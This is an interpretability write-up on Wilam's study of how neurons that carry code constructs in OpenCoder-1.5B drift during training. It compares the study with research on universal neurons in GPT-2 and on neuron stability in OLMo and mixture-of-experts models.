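Wilam concludes that the model depends increasingly on its current carriers throughout training. The evidence for an increase during the first 84 billion tokens is fairly good. After that, the two intervals overlap almost completely and the number of constructs in the last column stays at eight, so a further increase is less certain. The size of the effect also depends on how Wilam standardises the activations. With a single baseline for all positions, the final figure is 0.73 nats instead of 0.40.

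Over the whole period, the carriers' raw response to the construct didn't grow along with their effect on the loss. The raw size of the profile fell for 148 of the 169 constructs, so a researcher who measured importance by response size would have concluded that these neurons were becoming less important.

The last row of the table shows whether neurons that carried a construct earlier in training keep their function. Only 14% of the neurons in a construct's set at 84 billion tokens were still in it at the end of training. At that point, removing the old set raised the loss by 0.28 nats less than removing the current one. The effect of removing the old set was above the random average for 10 of 14 constructs, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

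Wilam therefore reports that the old set "cannot be separated from a random set". This is true of the test over all 14 constructs, but some old sets still seem to matter, perhaps because of the members they share with the current set. For four constructs, the old set beat all 320 random sets. If each old set were equivalent to a random one, the chance of this would be 1 in 321 per construct, and the expected number of such constructs would be 0.04.

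The random sets match the carriers only in size. Carriers tend to respond to many constructs, and removing such neurons may do more damage in general.

### Separating change from noise

Even at a single checkpoint, carrier sets from two batteries of prompts differ by about 16%. Wilam subtracts this figure from the turnover, which is the share of a carrier set's neurons that are no longer in the set at a later checkpoint. If the turnover were 46%, the corrected turnover would be 46% − 16% = 30%.

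This correction is probably cautious. Every checkpoint receives the same prompts, so some of the noise should cancel without it.

The gap between checkpoints also affects turnover, because more neurons leave over a longer period. Later checkpoints in the study are further apart, so Wilam compares pairs with similar gaps.

| Training steps between checkpoints | Corrected turnover at first | Corrected turnover later |
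|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54, from 4 billion tokens | 0.19, near 84 billion |
| 20,000–30,000 | 0.40, from 84 billion | 0.30, near the end |
| 50,000–100,000 | 0.53, from 84 billion | 0.35, near the end |

The sets changed more slowly as training went on, but the change over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was still about twice the noise at the end. The result doesn't depend on defining carriers as the top 5% of neurons. Wilam tried six cut-offs, which gave sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons, and found nearly the same rate of change with each, relative to the largest possible change.

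### Could the study have detected settling?

To find when these changes ended, Wilam looked for a checkpoint after which the share of carriers that stay in the set remains above a threshold, normally 70%. The first version of this rule gave dates for 12 constructs, all at the same late checkpoint. These dates were an artefact, because only close checkpoints were left for comparison near the end of training, so fewer neurons had time to leave. Wilam corrected the rule, and the new version gave no date for any of the 169 constructs.

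A rule that never detected settling would give the same result. Wilam therefore tested the corrected rule on curves with a known answer:

1. Take the measured turnover curve of a construct.
2. Change it so that the set settles at a chosen date, either abruptly or gradually, and add noise from other constructs' curves.
3. Apply the rule and check whether it detects the settling.

The settling dates ranged from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, with 338 trials for each combination of date and shape (abrupt or gradual). The rule detected at least 99% of abrupt settlings at every date. It detected at least 99% of gradual settlings at dates up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion. It assigned no date to any of the 338 unchanged curves.

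The drift is therefore very unlikely to have ended abruptly within the tested range, but it could have started to end gradually after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training. This gap matters because the measured changes were already slowing down. The data show that the carriers hadn't settled by the end, but don't rule out that they would settle with more training.

### Neurons return, but sets do not

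A neuron that leaves a carrier set often returns to it. Wilam counted about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, and 57% of these neurons later returned to the same construct's set. Among comparison neurons that were outside the set at the same time, 17% entered it later. Half of the returning neurons returned within 10,000 steps.

Small fluctuations around the 5% cut-off could produce many returns. Wilam checked for this by comparing the drop in each neuron's response with the difference between its two readings at one checkpoint. The drop was larger in 92.5% of departures, and these neurons returned about 3.3 times as often as the comparison group.

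But not every departing neuron fell far below the cut-off. About a third were still in the top 10%, while the comparison neurons could be anywhere outside the set. Matching the two groups on their distance from the cut-off would show how much of the 57% comes from neurons that fell just below it.

Individual neurons returned, but earlier sets did not recur as a whole. For 167 of the 169 constructs, every checkpoint's set was most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry the construct, from which training selects a changing sample.

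Suppose a pool of 1,000 neurons can respond to `for`, and 400 of them are in the carrier set at any time. A neuron that leaves the set is still in the pool, so it is more likely to be in the set later than a neuron outside the pool. But there are so many ways to choose 400 neurons out of 1,000 that the same combination is very unlikely to recur.

The real pool is either very large or changes over time. If it were fixed and each of its neurons were equally likely to be in the set, an overlap of 14% between distant checkpoints would imply a pool of about 53,000 neurons, over a third of the model.

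Wilam prefers the explanation that many combinations of neurons work equally well. Random variation in the training updates would then move the model from one combination to another without changing its predictions. The weights in layer 12, the only layer measured, fit this explanation. They moved less than they would have if every update had been independent, which means some updates partly undid earlier ones. Later updates could restore a neuron's old role in the same way.

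One well-known theory of such drift, derived for a small two-layer network, also predicts slower change for more frequent inputs. Wilam found no relationship between the constructs' frequency and how fast they changed. The explanation is therefore plausible but untested.

### Neurons that persist

Other research has found neurons that recur across models and stay recognisable during training. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they did the following:

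1. Find the neuron in each of the other four models whose activations correlate with it most strongly over 100 million tokens.
2. Find its highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons from those models.
3. Subtract the second correlation from the first and average over the four models.

A neuron counted as universal if the average correlation of its best matches exceeded the average for the mixtures by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 would qualify, because the difference is 0.6.

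In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, such as responding to a particular word, a comma in the previous token or a medical text. Gurnee and colleagues still take the low percentage as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a model's behaviour.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 small models. Between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, over 80% of these neurons remained universal. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in layers 2 to 5.

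This measure counts a neuron as remaining universal if it closely matches some neuron in another model at each checkpoint. A neuron could match one for commas at the first checkpoint and one for brackets at the second and still count as persistent, so the measure doesn't directly test whether a neuron keeps its label. Correlating each neuron's activations with its own at the earlier checkpoint would test this directly.

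Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all universal neurons changed the predictions much more than removing all the others. Universal neurons make up about 5% of the total, so this would mean the model works almost normally without 95% of its MLP neurons. Such a surprising result needs replication, or a clearer description of which neurons they removed.

### How both results can hold

Universal neurons are a small group selected because they behave alike in several models. A neuron is included in a carrier set because of its response in one model, whether or not another model has a similar neuron. Most universal neurons could therefore keep their roles while most members of a carrier set change. No version of OpenCoder-1.5B trained from a different seed has been published, so it is unknown how many of its carriers are universal. Neurons that belonged to many carrier sets dropped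 out of them slightly less often (a rank correlation of −0.175), which weakly suggests that broadly useful neurons are more stable.

The gap between checkpoints doesn't explain the difference by itself. GPT-2's checkpoints were 100,000 steps apart, but Wilam also found substantial changes over 50,000 to 100,000 steps.

How researchers choose neurons may matter more. Wilam reports that in a 2026 study by Yao and colleagues on subject-verb agreement in Pythia models, the number of neurons that mattered for the task fell from 555 to a few dozen, which then largely persisted, while the attention heads involved kept changing. A few neurons with strong effects could be more stable than thousands selected by their response.

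However, selecting neurons by their effect doesn't always give a stable set. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored neurons on 906 facts with a version of Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability measure. They calculated the overlap between the top 1% of neurons at consecutive checkpoints by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. In OLMo-7B, an ordinary transformer, the overlap peaked at 10.2% and fell to 4.9% by 600,000 steps. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, it reached 44.2% by the end of training.

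Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the experts. The two models also had different training data and different numbers of layers, so comparing one model of each kind can't confirm this. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that OpenCoder's rate of drift is typical.

Stability also seems to depend on the stage of training. Zhou and colleagues compared neuron importance rankings between neighbouring checkpoints of mixture-of-experts models. The median rank correlations were 0.842 to 0.939 during pretraining and 0.997 to 0.998 during post-training, when developers adapt the pretrained model to tasks such as following instructions. If this also holds for ordinary code models, a neuron's label from the final pretrained model is more likely to hold for the instruction-tuned version than for an earlier pretraining checkpoint.

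### One training run

The drift result has the same main limits as the calibrated profile (one author, one model and artificial prompts), and it comes from a single training run. It contradicts Wilam's prediction, which makes it less likely that wishful thinking shaped the analysis. By the first checkpoint, after 4.19 billion tokens, every construct already had a fairly repeatable carrier set, so the study doesn't show how the sets first formed.

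The constant learning rate may be the most important limit. Larger updates make neurons more likely to change roles, and many training schedules reduce the rate towards the end, which is called annealing. Wilam also examined 24 checkpoints from an annealing phase that began at 1.57 trillion tokens and lasted for about 100 billion. For all 169 constructs, the carrier sets changed less over the same number of steps than they did at the constant rate.

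OpenCoder's developers changed the mix of training data and the learning rate at the same time, so either change could have caused the slowdown. The phase was also too short to show whether the sets would have settled. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.
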